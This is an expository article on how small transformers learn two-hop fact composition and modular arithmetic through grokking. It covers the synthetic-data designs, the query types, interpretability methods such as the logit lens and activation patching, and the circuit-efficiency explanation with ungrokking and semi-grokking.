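# Training phases and circuit competition when transformers learn to compose facts

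## The two-hop task and how training on it is measured

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, store facts in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In latent composition, a model combines two or more stored facts into an answer without writing out the step between them. For example, a model that has stored that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 could answer "When was Barack's wife born?" by going from Barack to Michelle and from Michelle to 1964. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this research, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this implicit reasoning. In explicit reasoning, the model writes out its steps as text before it answers.

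A model can also answer the question correctly by having stored "Barack's wife was born in 1964" as a single fact. Both methods give the same answer, and they are hard to tell apart in a model trained on web text because nobody can rule out that the sentence was in the training data. So researchers train small transformers from scratch on invented facts and keep a list of every fact they include. Models trained this way memorize composed answers first and learn to compose only much later. Researchers still dispute whether, in the meantime, a more efficient general method gradually replaces a less efficient store of memorized answers.

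Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used the Barack example and built the experimental design that most later studies copy. Its unit is the atomic fact, in which a head entity and a relation lead to a tail entity: (Barack, wife) → Michelle. A composed fact, or two-hop query, leaves out the middle: (Barack, wife, birth year) → 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity. She ends the first hop and begins the second, and the query never names her. In general, with h for head, b for bridge and t for tail:

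(h, r1) → b and (b, r2) → t together give (h, r1, r2) → t.

The training data never state this rule. They contain only examples of it.

### The synthetic world

The standard version of the data has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 different relations, chosen at random, and each of these links it to another random entity, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. The entities and relations are arbitrary symbols, so "Barack" and "wife" stand in here for something like entity 17 and relation 52.

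Because the facts are random, a model cannot reach high accuracy on unseen queries by plausible guessing. With real-world facts, one can guess that a recent president's wife was born in the twentieth century. Here, a model that doesn't look up the facts can at most learn which entities ever follow a given relation. Each relation occurs in about 200 atomic facts, so that still leaves up to 200 candidates.

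Wang and colleagues randomly assign 95% of the atomic facts (38,000) to be in-distribution (ID) facts, which appear in training both on their own and inside composed facts. The other 2,000 are out-of-distribution (OOD) facts, which appear in training only on their own. The model does train on the OOD facts and learn them, despite their name. The split is by fact, not by entity, so Michelle can have both ID and OOD facts.

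The training set contains 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 composed facts, and each composed fact combines two ID facts. The ratio of composed facts to ID atomic facts, written φ, is 7.2. An entity has 19 outgoing ID facts on average, so the ID facts can form roughly 722,000 composed facts. Training uses about 38% of these, and the test queries come from the rest.

Some studies use values of φ other than 7.2. Wang and colleagues varied it, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, set it to 18 in the same world to speed up learning, so their step counts are hard to compare with those of other studies. The symbol's meaning also varies. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses φ in the main text for the proportion used to split facts into ID and OOD, and in the appendix for the composed-to-atomic ratio.

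### Four kinds of query

Four facts are enough to build every kind of test query. Two of them lead to Michelle and two lead away from her. Let the ID facts be (Barack, wife) → Michelle and (Michelle, birth year) → 1964, and let the OOD facts be (Craig, sister) → Michelle and (Michelle, home town) → Chicago. Each way in pairs with each way out:

| Query | First hop | Second hop | Answer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
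| When was Barack's wife born? | ID | ID | 1964 | II |
| When was Craig's sister born? | OOD | ID | 1964 | OI |
| What is the home town of Barack's wife? | ID | OOD | Chicago | IO |
| What is the home town of Craig's sister? | OOD | OOD | Chicago | OO |

Suppose (Malia, mother) → Michelle is also an ID fact. Training may then include "When was Malia's mother born?", and fitting this example gives the model some practice at reaching 1964 through Michelle. The question about Barack's wife is held out of training as an II test. "What is the home town of Malia's mother?" can't appear in training because its second hop is an OOD fact.

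The letters come from *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which tested all four types separately. Correct answers to held-out II queries count as in-distribution generalization, those to OI queries as cross-distribution generalization, and those to OO queries as systematic generalization.

OO queries are scarce. An entity has one outgoing OOD fact on average, so 2,000 OOD facts chain into only about 2,000 such queries, and Zhang and colleagues, who rebuilt the same world, ended up with 1,987. (Ye and colleagues list 3,000 test queries of every type, OO included, which is hard to square with this arithmetic.)

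Papers in this field use "OOD generalization" to mean different things, so some of their results only appear to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that OOD generalization never appeared in the standard transformer, but they tested only OO queries. Ye and colleagues offered their success on OI queries as a challenge to the view that OOD generalization is impossible, but their models also failed on OO queries. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, use the term for two skills, answering OO queries and following chains longer than any in training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, use two separate sets of 500 entities and take their OOD questions from the set that never appears in a composed training fact. This is a stricter version of the OO test, since in the standard world Michelle can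 be a bridge for ID facts during training and appear again in an OO test.

### From tokens to a trained model

A transformer processes its input as tokens. Here each entity and relation is one token, so the query about Barack's wife has three tokens (Barack, wife, birth year) and the answer is a fourth. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position, partly by using the vectors at other positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Wang and colleagues used a GPT-2-style model with 8 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, much smaller than commercial language models, and Ye and colleagues used the same size for their main experiments.

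Under causal masking, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Ye and colleagues point out that the hidden states at the first relation are therefore identical in an atomic query and in a two-hop query that begins the same way. For example, the state at "wife" cannot depend on whether "birth year" follows, so any change that training on (Barack, wife) → Michelle makes to that state also applies to every longer query that starts with Barack's wife.

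At the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities, and the model predicts the most probable token. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and no finite set of logits gives a loss of zero. Even when every training answer is right, the loss still falls if the logits grow, and the easiest way to grow them is to make the parameters larger.

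Most of these studies compute the loss on the final answer alone. Ordinary language models learn to predict every token, including those the context does not determine. For example, any fact about Michelle might come after "Barack's wife's". Zhang and Chen warn that findings from answer-only training may not hold for models trained on every token.

Weight decay limits the growth of the parameters by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. Its effect shows up in the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared parameters. At the settings of Wang and colleagues (a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1), the decay multiplies each weight by 0.99999 per step. A weight that received no gradient from the loss would shrink by only about 1% over 1,000 steps, but would fall to about 37% of its original size over 100,000. This is one reason a model can keep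 changing long after it has fitted its data.

Training saturation is the point at which accuracy on the training data is nearly perfect. Wang and colleagues place it at over 99% on both atomic and composed training facts. Grokking is delayed generalization, in which accuracy on unseen cases rises long after saturation. Researchers first saw it in small networks learning modular arithmetic.

### Reading hidden states and replacing them

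Accuracy curves show when a model begins to answer new queries. To find out how it does so, researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network's computation that each carry out one way of getting from input to answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a reported circuit is usually a set of components that suffices for some behaviour but isn't claimed to be the smallest such set.

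A memorizing circuit stores the answer to each composed fact separately, while a generalizing circuit looks up two atomic facts in turn. Zhang and Chen use a broader definition of memorizing, which also covers a second hop that works only for entities that served as bridges in training. By their definition, a model with perfect II accuracy could still be a memorizer.

A transformer normally converts only its last layer's hidden state into logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a state from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For example, if "Michelle" is the top token for the state at "wife" in a middle layer, the bridge entity is readable there. He and colleagues sort their models' runs this way, marking a run "bridge found" when a decoded state matches the correct bridge.

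This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at an earlier one, and that information the model relies on may never rank first. Both limitations matter for two-hop queries. While their model was still memorizing and could not yet answer new II queries, Ye and colleagues could already read the bridge from the middle-layer state in 92.1% of cases with an ID first hop. This is unsurprising given causal masking, because the atomic fact (Barack, wife) → Michelle already trains the state at "wife" to lead to "Michelle", whether or not anything later uses it.

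They also found the opposite gap in a model trained on composed facts but not on the ID atomic facts behind them. Early in training, the model could supply some of the missing atomic facts. It later lost that ability while its accuracy on new II queries kept rising, so a state can apparently serve as a bridge without being readable as one.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher saves a hidden state from one input, substitutes it for the model's own state during a run on a second input, and observes the output. Ye and colleagues built a version for bridge entities. Suppose the model answers "Which college did Sasha's father attend?" with "Columbia", using Barack as the bridge entity. The researcher takes the state at "wife" from a query about Barack's wife and puts it in the same layer at "father". If the output changes to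 "Princeton", where Michelle studied, the patched state represented Michelle in a form that the rest of the model could use. Neither run would have produced "Princeton" without the patch, so a chance match is unlikely.

Wang and colleagues used a looser test. They replaced a state with one from a slightly altered query and counted how often the prediction changed at all, which measures how much the output depends on that state but not what the state represents. Zhang and colleagues instead swapped in a state for the same bridge entity from a different atomic fact and checked whether the model still answered correctly. A correct answer could also mean that the model ignores that position, so as a control they put random noise there and checked that accuracy dropped.

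Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patches that restore a behaviour from patches that break one. Restoring a behaviour shows that the patched state was sufficient for it, while breaking one shows that the state was necessary. Neither result implies the other, and both hold only for the kinds of input tested. If a network has two routes to the same output, breaking either one alone changes nothing because the other still produces the output. A model partway between memorizing and composing could be such a network. If it has both stored "1964" for Barack's wife and learned to reach that answer through Michelle, spoiling the Michelle state may leave the answer intact, and a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that the model does not compose.

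## Modular arithmetic: delayed generalization and the circuit-efficiency explanation

In addition modulo 113, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can train a small transformer on some of them and test it on all the rest. Each number is an arbitrary token, like the entities in the synthetic world of facts. As with composed facts, the transformer can memorize its training answers or learn a general rule, but here the rule doesn't require looking up any stored facts.

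### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported delayed generalization in *Grokking*, the paper that gave the phenomenon its name. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, with half of all equations in the training set. A two-layer transformer got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance for about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after almost a million.

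The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On another task, multiplying permutations of five objects, the networks needed at least about a quarter of the full table to generalize. Near that limit, a 1% cut in training data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose almost together. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

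Power and colleagues found that weight decay helped more than any other change to training they tried. It more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which is a difficulty for explanations of grokking that depend on weight decay.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered the algorithm of a network that had grokked addition modulo 113. They had trained the network, a one-layer transformer, on 30% of the input pairs (about 3,800) for 40,000 epochs with a weight decay of 1. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, was a single update.

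The network represents numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock. Turning by a and then by b ends at the position of a + b. Adding 113 returns to the same position, so the final position represents the sum modulo 113. The network uses several such circles, each with its own frequency k. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113.

The network first converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. Its middle layers then combine these using the standard rules for adding angles. Multiplying the two cosines and subtracting the product of the two sines gives the cosine of the combined angle, w_k(a + b), and a similar rule gives its sine. Finally, the output layer gives each candidate answer c a logit built from

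cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

added up over the frequencies. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when c is the correct remainder.

A single circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and four others trained from different random starting weights each used three or four of their own. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting the five key frequencies from the logits reduced performance to chance. Deleting everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the other frequencies were adding only noise.

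### The circuit forms before test accuracy jumps

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could track how far the circuit had developed during training. They defined two progress measures, quantities inside the model that change before its behaviour does.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits. It falls as the rotation circuit becomes able to produce correct answers on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are removed. Memorized answers are spread across many frequencies, so removing five of them raises the loss only slightly in a network that has only memorized. Excluded loss rises once the network depends on the rotation circuit for its training answers.

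These measures divided the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The generalizing circuit grows steadily for 8,000 epochs, while the accuracy curves look like those of a network that has memorized its data and stopped learning. Test accuracy jumps only after that circuit is in place. Until then, the memorized solution adds wrong scores on unseen questions, and these outweigh the right ones.

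Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay. The sum of the squared weights fell gradually during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. In a run without weight decay, the network never grokked and excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the rotation circuit did not form. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay in some runs, so these networks seem to have needed some form of regularization.

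Both progress measures depend on the key frequencies, which are known only from the trained network. Nanda and colleagues could not use the measures to predict when the jump in generalization would come.

Later studies support this order of events but differ on what happens at the end. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a final stage in two-layer networks that fits the term *cleanup*, in which weight decay prunes the frequencies that the final algorithm does not use. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) traced the influence of each parameter and training step in a transformer learning addition modulo 113. They confirmed the earlier phases but described the last one as an alignment, in which the input embeddings and final layers adjust to a process that the network had already learned after memorizing. The jump in accuracy may therefore come partly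 from this adjustment, as well as from the removal of memorized answers.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar replacement in a different task and a simpler network. The input was a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer was the product of three of them at fixed positions that the network had to discover. Before the jump in test accuracy, the predictions depended on a large part of the network's 1,000 hidden neurons. Afterwards, 6 or 8 neurons were enough to reproduce all of them. The weights of these neurons grew rapidly just before the jump, while those of the others shrank. Merrill and colleagues caution that the early network is "not exactly memorizing". In modular addition, the early network already answers b + a correctly if a + b was in the training data.

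### Why weight decay would favour the general solution

None of this explains why weight decay should remove the memorized answers and leave the rotation circuit alone. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that the rotation circuit gives larger logits for the same parameter norm. They write the quantity that training minimizes as

L = L_cross-entropy + (α/2)·‖θ‖²

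where ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm and α sets the strength of weight decay. Once every training answer is right, the first term still pushes the parameters up, while the second pushes them down. Training settles where the two balance.

Suppose a network contains two circuits that each answer every training question correctly. If one needs a smaller norm to produce the same logits, it is more efficient. Using that circuit to produce more of the logits reduces the penalty without hurting the training answers, so training can keep changing the network long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

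On this account, grokking has three ingredients:

1. The task has a circuit that generalizes, as well as one that only memorizes.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit develops more slowly. Otherwise it would dominate from the start, and there would be no delay.

Varma and colleagues tested whether these are enough by building a simulation that contains nothing else. It replaces the two circuits with two fixed lookup tables. The generalizing table gives a logit of 1 to the correct answer for every question. The memorizing table does the same for training questions, but for each test question it gives a logit of 1 to a wrong answer. Training adjusts only the weight on each table, w_G for the generalizing one and w_M for the memorizing one:

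logits = w_G × generalizing table + w_M × memorizing table

On a training question, the correct answer gets a logit of w_G + w_M, so only the sum matters, not how much each table contributes. On a test question, the correct answer gets w_G and a wrong answer gets w_M, so the prediction is right only if w_G is larger.

Giving the generalizing table a norm of 1 and the memorizing table a norm of 2 makes the generalizing table more efficient. It also learns more slowly, because each table's weight is the product of two factors and the generalizing table starts with a smaller one. The gradient on each factor is proportional to the other factor, so a small factor slows the other's growth. In both tables, one factor starts at zero, so the weight does too. The other factor starts at 1 for the memorizing table and 0.005 for the generalizing table. This factor scales both the gradient and the product,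 so the first update raises the memorizing weight, w_M, 40,000 times as much as the generalizing weight, w_G.

With all three ingredients, the simulation grokked. The memorizing weight grew quickly, and training loss fell while test loss stayed high. The generalizing weight became significant only around step 2,500. It then took over from the memorizing weight, and both test loss and the total norm fell.

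Varma and colleagues then changed one ingredient at a time. When they raised the generalizing table's norm to 4, making it less efficient than the memorizing one, its weight never grew and test loss stayed high. When they gave both tables a starting factor of 1, so that they developed equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss, without delay. Removing the generalizing table needs no simulation, because nothing would then produce correct test answers. Training on random labels creates this situation in a real network.

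The simulation shows that the three ingredients can produce grokking, but its norms and speeds were set by hand, so it doesn't show that real networks have these ingredients. Earlier work on addition modulo 113 identified a generalizing circuit and showed that it develops slowly. Varma and colleagues then split a network's logits into a part that fits the rotation algorithm and a remainder, which they treat as memorized. In one randomly chosen run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. The rotation part had overtaken the remainder by step 1,500, but test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. This method tends to overestimate the rotation part, so the actual crossover may have come later than step 1,500.

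Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, timed how long transformers of different sizes took to generalize in modular division, and how long the same transformers took to memorize an equally large set of random answers. Small models generalized faster than they could memorize, and they generalized without delay even when they had enough capacity to memorize everything. As models grew, memorization sped up more than generalization did. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorization became faster than generalization, though with a systematic offset. This supports the idea that grokking needs a slow generalizing circuit, with the complication that a network may do some memorizing while it learns to generalize.

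A larger efficiency gap also seems to lengthen the delay. If weight decay shrinks a network's norm by a constant fraction at each step, the time it takes to fall from the memorizing norm to the generalizing norm grows with the logarithm of their ratio. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports this relationship for modular addition and modular multiplication.

### How two circuits share a logit

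Whether training eliminates the less efficient circuit depends on how quickly the norm rises as a circuit's output grows.

In a simple network with κ layers and no bias terms, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Conversely, multiplying the output by w requires multiplying the parameters by only w^(1/κ). Varma and colleagues use this to model the cost of each circuit. A circuit with norm P at weight 1 has norm w^(1/κ)·P at weight w, and so contributes

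w^(2/κ)·P²

to the squared norm that weight decay penalizes.

Suppose that the correct answer needs a logit of 9, and that the generalizing circuit has norm 1 and the memorizing circuit norm 2. The cross-entropy loss on the training data is the same however the circuits divide up the 9, so only the squared norm matters:

| Logit from generalizing circuit | Logit from memorizing circuit | Squared norm, κ = 1.2 | Squared norm, κ = 2 | Squared norm, κ = 3 |
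|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 | 22.5 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | 36.0 | 17.3 |

At κ = 1.2, the value used in the simulation, the most efficient arrangement is an 8-to-1 mixture. At κ = 2 and κ = 3, the most efficient arrangement gives everything to the generalizing circuit.

The reason lies in the cost of the last bit of weight, which is the slope of the expression above:

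(2/κ)·w^(2/κ − 1)·P²

When κ is below 2, this slope is zero at w = 0 and rises with w. The first bit of weight on the memorizing circuit then adds almost nothing to the penalty, while extending the already large generalizing circuit adds more, so moving a little weight to the less efficient memorizing circuit always lowers the total. When κ is above 2, the slope is steepest near zero and flattens as w grows, so adding weight to whichever circuit already has the most raises the penalty least. At exactly 2, the slope is constant, and each unit of logit adds 1 to the penalty if it comes from the generalizing circuit and 4 if it comes from the memorizing one.

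For κ below 2, the best mixture is the one at which the two slopes are equal:

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

At κ = 1.2 the exponent is 3, so a norm ratio of 2 gives 2³ = 8, as in the table. At κ = 1 the exponent is 2, so the same ratio gives a split of 4 to 1. Varma and colleagues prove the general result for any number of circuits, assuming all produce the same logits on the training data.

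A mixture can still answer test questions well. With a split of 8 to 1 and 113 possible answers, the correct test answer gets a logit of 8 and the memorized wrong answer gets 1, so the correct answer has a probability of about 96%.

Taken literally, the comparison with layers implies that one circuit would take over completely in any network with two or more layers. Varma and colleagues did not commit to either this outcome or a mixture of circuits for real transformers, and they later found mixtures in their experiments. So κ is probably best understood as a parameter of the simplified model, not a count of layers.

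### The critical dataset size

The simulation assumes that the generalizing circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues argue that whether this is true depends on the amount of training data.

Suppose we add one example to a dataset that a network has already learned. If the network already predicts the new example correctly, the same parameters can keep producing the same logits. Otherwise, the network needs extra parameter norm to fit it. A generalizing circuit always predicts the new example correctly, so its efficiency should not depend on the size of the dataset. A memorizing circuit nearly always needs the extra norm, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows.

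With only a handful of examples, memorizing should be cheaper than building a circuit for modular addition. If P_M(D) is the norm that memorizing D examples requires for a given logit, it starts below the constant P_G and rises with D. The critical dataset size, D_crit, is where they meet:

P_M(D_crit) = P_G

A network should grok if its training set is much larger than D_crit and it trains for long enough. If the training set is much smaller than D_crit, weight decay favours memorization, and the network should never generalize. When a task has very few possible questions, even a training set containing all of them may be smaller than D_crit. Wang and colleagues later adapted this reasoning to composed facts.

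To test the argument, Varma and colleagues trained networks that contained only one of the circuits. They produced memorizing networks by training on random answers, which leave no rule to find. They produced generalizing networks by training on large datasets and keeping the networks in which the rotation pattern accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They then varied the dataset size and the weight decay and compared networks with similar logits. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm but the generalizing networks did not.

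The results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones. Different sets of key frequencies may differ in efficiency, in which case D_crit would vary from run to run.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found that the amount of data a model needs to generalize also depends on its size. On addition modulo 113, transformers with a hidden size of 64 reached near-perfect validation accuracy with 3,000 training examples, while those with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000. When models had to memorize a set of random answers while learning an arithmetic task, the smallest one that could generalize was about 1,570 times as large as with the arithmetic alone. Fact composition similarly requires a model to memorize thousands of atomic facts while it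 learns the rule for combining them.

### Ungrokking

If the balance between circuits depends on dataset size, then removing data should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until the networks answered every one correctly. They then continued training on small subsets of those sums, with the answers unchanged. In one set of runs, the subsets had between 390 and 1,494 examples.

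On the smallest subsets, the networks went back to memorizing, which is called ungrokking. They still answered every remaining training question correctly, but their accuracy on other questions fell to almost zero. Final test accuracy dropped from high to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, as predicted if there is a critical size. Varma and colleagues, who named the effect, also found it in other modular arithmetic tasks and in permutation tasks.

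This is the most persuasive of their experiments. The network has already found the general solution and still fits all its data, but then loses that solution. Explanations in which the network simply takes a long time to find the general solution cannot easily account for this.

### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. In the simplified model with κ = 1.2, circuits with equal norms split the weight equally, but the split is very sensitive to small differences in norm. A memorizing circuit with twice the norm of the generalizing one gets a ninth of the total weight, while one with half the norm gets eight ninths. A network could therefore reach middling test accuracy, but only in a narrow range around the critical size. Varma and colleagues call a delayed rise to such a level semi-grokking. Their theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't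 require it, since one circuit might instead dominate completely.

Semi-grokking was hard to produce because networks take extremely long to generalize near the critical dataset size, and random variation moves the threshold. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, slightly above their estimate of the threshold. At least 6 of the 200 showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training. The example they present finished with a test accuracy of 83%.

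Many of the others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time and then generalized completely. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the generalizing circuit. They expect that many of the 6 or so would also have reached full accuracy with more training, so it isn't certain that any of these mixtures was final.

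These runs also show how much a finding of "no grokking" can depend on how long the network is trained. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in 40,000 epochs with 20% of the data, or about 2,550 examples. Some networks in the semi-grokking experiment generalized with fewer examples, but only after millions of epochs.

Huang and colleagues also report semi-grokking, over a range of about 1,000 training examples for each model size. But most of their evidence is accuracy averaged over 11 runs, and a middling average could also occur if some networks generalized fully and others not at all.

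Semi-grokking and ungrokking experiments give different estimates of the threshold, D_crit. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked kept about 70% when trained further on only 800 to 1,000. If D_crit depended only on the efficiency of the two circuits, the starting weights would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

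### Does the strength of weight decay move the threshold?

Their theory also predicts that the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, even though grokking itself depends on weight decay. The formula for the split between two circuits contains the norms and κ but not the weight decay strength α, because α multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally. Stronger weight decay therefore makes the total logit smaller without changing each circuit's share of it.

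The ungrokking experiments are consistent with this. When Varma and colleagues repeated them with different strengths of weight decay, the curves of final test accuracy against dataset size were almost identical. The same was true for most of the other tasks.

The results look different when networks are trained from random weights. On addition modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues found that networks never generalized with a weight decay of 1 but did with a weight decay of 5. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) tested very small networks on addition modulo 10, always training on 80% of the questions. The share that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0.

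These results don't necessarily contradict the prediction, which concerns where training ends up, not how long it takes. A network that has already grokked contains both kinds of solution, and further training only has to adjust the balance between them. A network with random weights must first find the generalizing circuit, and with weak weight decay it may not do so before training ends. With very strong weight decay it may fail to learn anything, and the theory doesn't cover networks that cannot fit their training data. Even so, the independence Varma and colleagues confirmed applies to ungrokking. In ordinary training, the strength of weight decay can determine whether a network generalizes in the time available.

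The theory has a harder time explaining grokking without weight decay, as in the million-step run that made the phenomenon famous. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent may have a weak tendency towards efficient solutions, which would add to the effect of weight decay and explain why grokking is slower without it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) offers some support for the role of weight decay by comparing rules for updating a network's weights. Networks failed to generalize under rules that can preserve weight that has no effect on the training answers and that weight decay would otherwise remove. But Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, reject the explanation because their networks generalized without weight decay, and with rising norms, when they learned from the outputs of a network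 that had already grokked.

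## The 2024 fact-composition experiment: from memorized answers to a two-step circuit

Wang and colleagues extended the study of grokking from modular arithmetic to stored facts and explained it with the efficiency theory. Their main run used the standard world of 2,000 entities with φ = 7.2. They trained the 8-layer model with AdamW, an update rule that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. They set weight decay to 0.1 and used 512 examples per step.

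Accuracy on both atomic and composed training facts passed 99% at around step 14,000. Accuracy on held-out II queries had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but it kept rising and came close to 100% at roughly step 700,000, about 50 times as many steps. One pass through the 313,600 training examples takes about 610 steps, so the model fitted its training data in about 23 passes but needed more than 1,100 to compose facts reliably. Accuracy on OO queries was still zero after 2 million steps.

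Later runs support this outline. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment at the same φ. Their model also fitted its training data first, then learned II queries, and stayed near chance on OO queries. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) used a weight decay of 0.03 and a much smaller world of 200 entities and 20 relations. With the original kind of training data, accuracy on OO queries again stayed near zero.

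### How the two-step circuit forms

To find out what changes after about step 14,000, Wang and colleagues saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout a training run with φ = 9.0. They ran the same tests on each checkpoint, using 300 composed facts from the training set. The model answers these correctly at every checkpoint after saturation, so differences between those checkpoints reflect how it reaches the answers.

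Their first test was their version of activation patching, called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on (Barack, wife, birth year), which gives 1964.
2. Replace "wife" with another relation that leads to a different answer, such as "mother", and save the hidden state at that position.
3. Repeat the first run with the saved state in place of the original one, in the same layer, and check whether the answer is still 1964.

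The state's causal strength is the share of examples in which the answer changes. Wang and colleagues measured it at all three positions in layers 1 to 7. At saturation, the layer-5 state at "wife" had very little influence on the answer, but its influence then grew substantially as the model learned to answer new II queries.

The second test used the logit lens. Wang and colleagues took the rank of a chosen token in each decoded state and averaged 1/rank over the examples, so a token that always ranks first scores 1 and one that always ranks second scores 0.5. In the layer-5 state at "wife", the bridge entity, Michelle, scored high from saturation onwards. In the layer-5 state at "birth year", the score of "birth year" rose during grokking.

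The model has to learn to represent the second relation, even though it has just read that token, because it cannot use the relation until the bridge entity is available. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found at the end of training, the lower layers look up Barack's wife and place Michelle, the bridge entity, in the layer-5 state at "wife". Meanwhile, they carry "birth year" up to layer 5 at its own position. The upper layers then combine the two and look up 1964.

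After grokking, changing "Barack" or "wife" no longer affected the layer-5 state at "birth year", which supports this account. The final position therefore has no information about Barack's wife at that depth and must get it from earlier positions in later layers. Zhang and colleagues also found the handover at layer 5 in their own model. After that layer, the probability of the second relation at the final position falls and that of the answer rises. The handover changed layers only during early memorization.

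Since Michelle was readable before grokking, the second hop is apparently the part that forms late. The distinction may be less clear when names are longer than one token. Wang and colleagues also trained models in which every entity had a first and a last name, each shared with other entities. In the model where 40 entities shared each name, they trained a linear classifier to recover the bridge entity's second name from the layer-5 state. Its accuracy rose throughout grokking and reached 100%, so the first hop's output was still incomplete when training accuracy saturated. Generalization also came later when more entities shared each name.

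The causal strengths changed smoothly and always in the same direction. They show no point at which the model switched methods.

### Why OO queries fail

The circuit may also explain why the model fails on OO queries. To find the home town of Craig's sister, the model needs (Michelle, home town) → Chicago, which it has learned as an atomic fact and can look up in its lower layers. But the second hop takes place in the upper layers, and no training example required this fact there. Wang and colleagues found that layer 5 contains the correct bridge entity and second relation for OO queries too, so the failure must come later.

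A second task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two entities, for example by age. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the model can retrieve both ages at once in its lower layers and compare them in its upper layers. It needs only one copy of each fact, and it learned to compare entities using facts that had appeared in training only on their own, not in comparisons. In the composition task, accuracy on OO queries also rose, though slowly, when the upper and lower halves of the model shared their weights.

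### Evidence for a memorizing circuit

Direct interventions support the two-step circuit, but the evidence for the memorizing circuit is less direct. Wang and colleagues conclude that, before grokking, the model is "very likely mostly memorizing", mapping (Barack, wife, birth year) straight to 1964.

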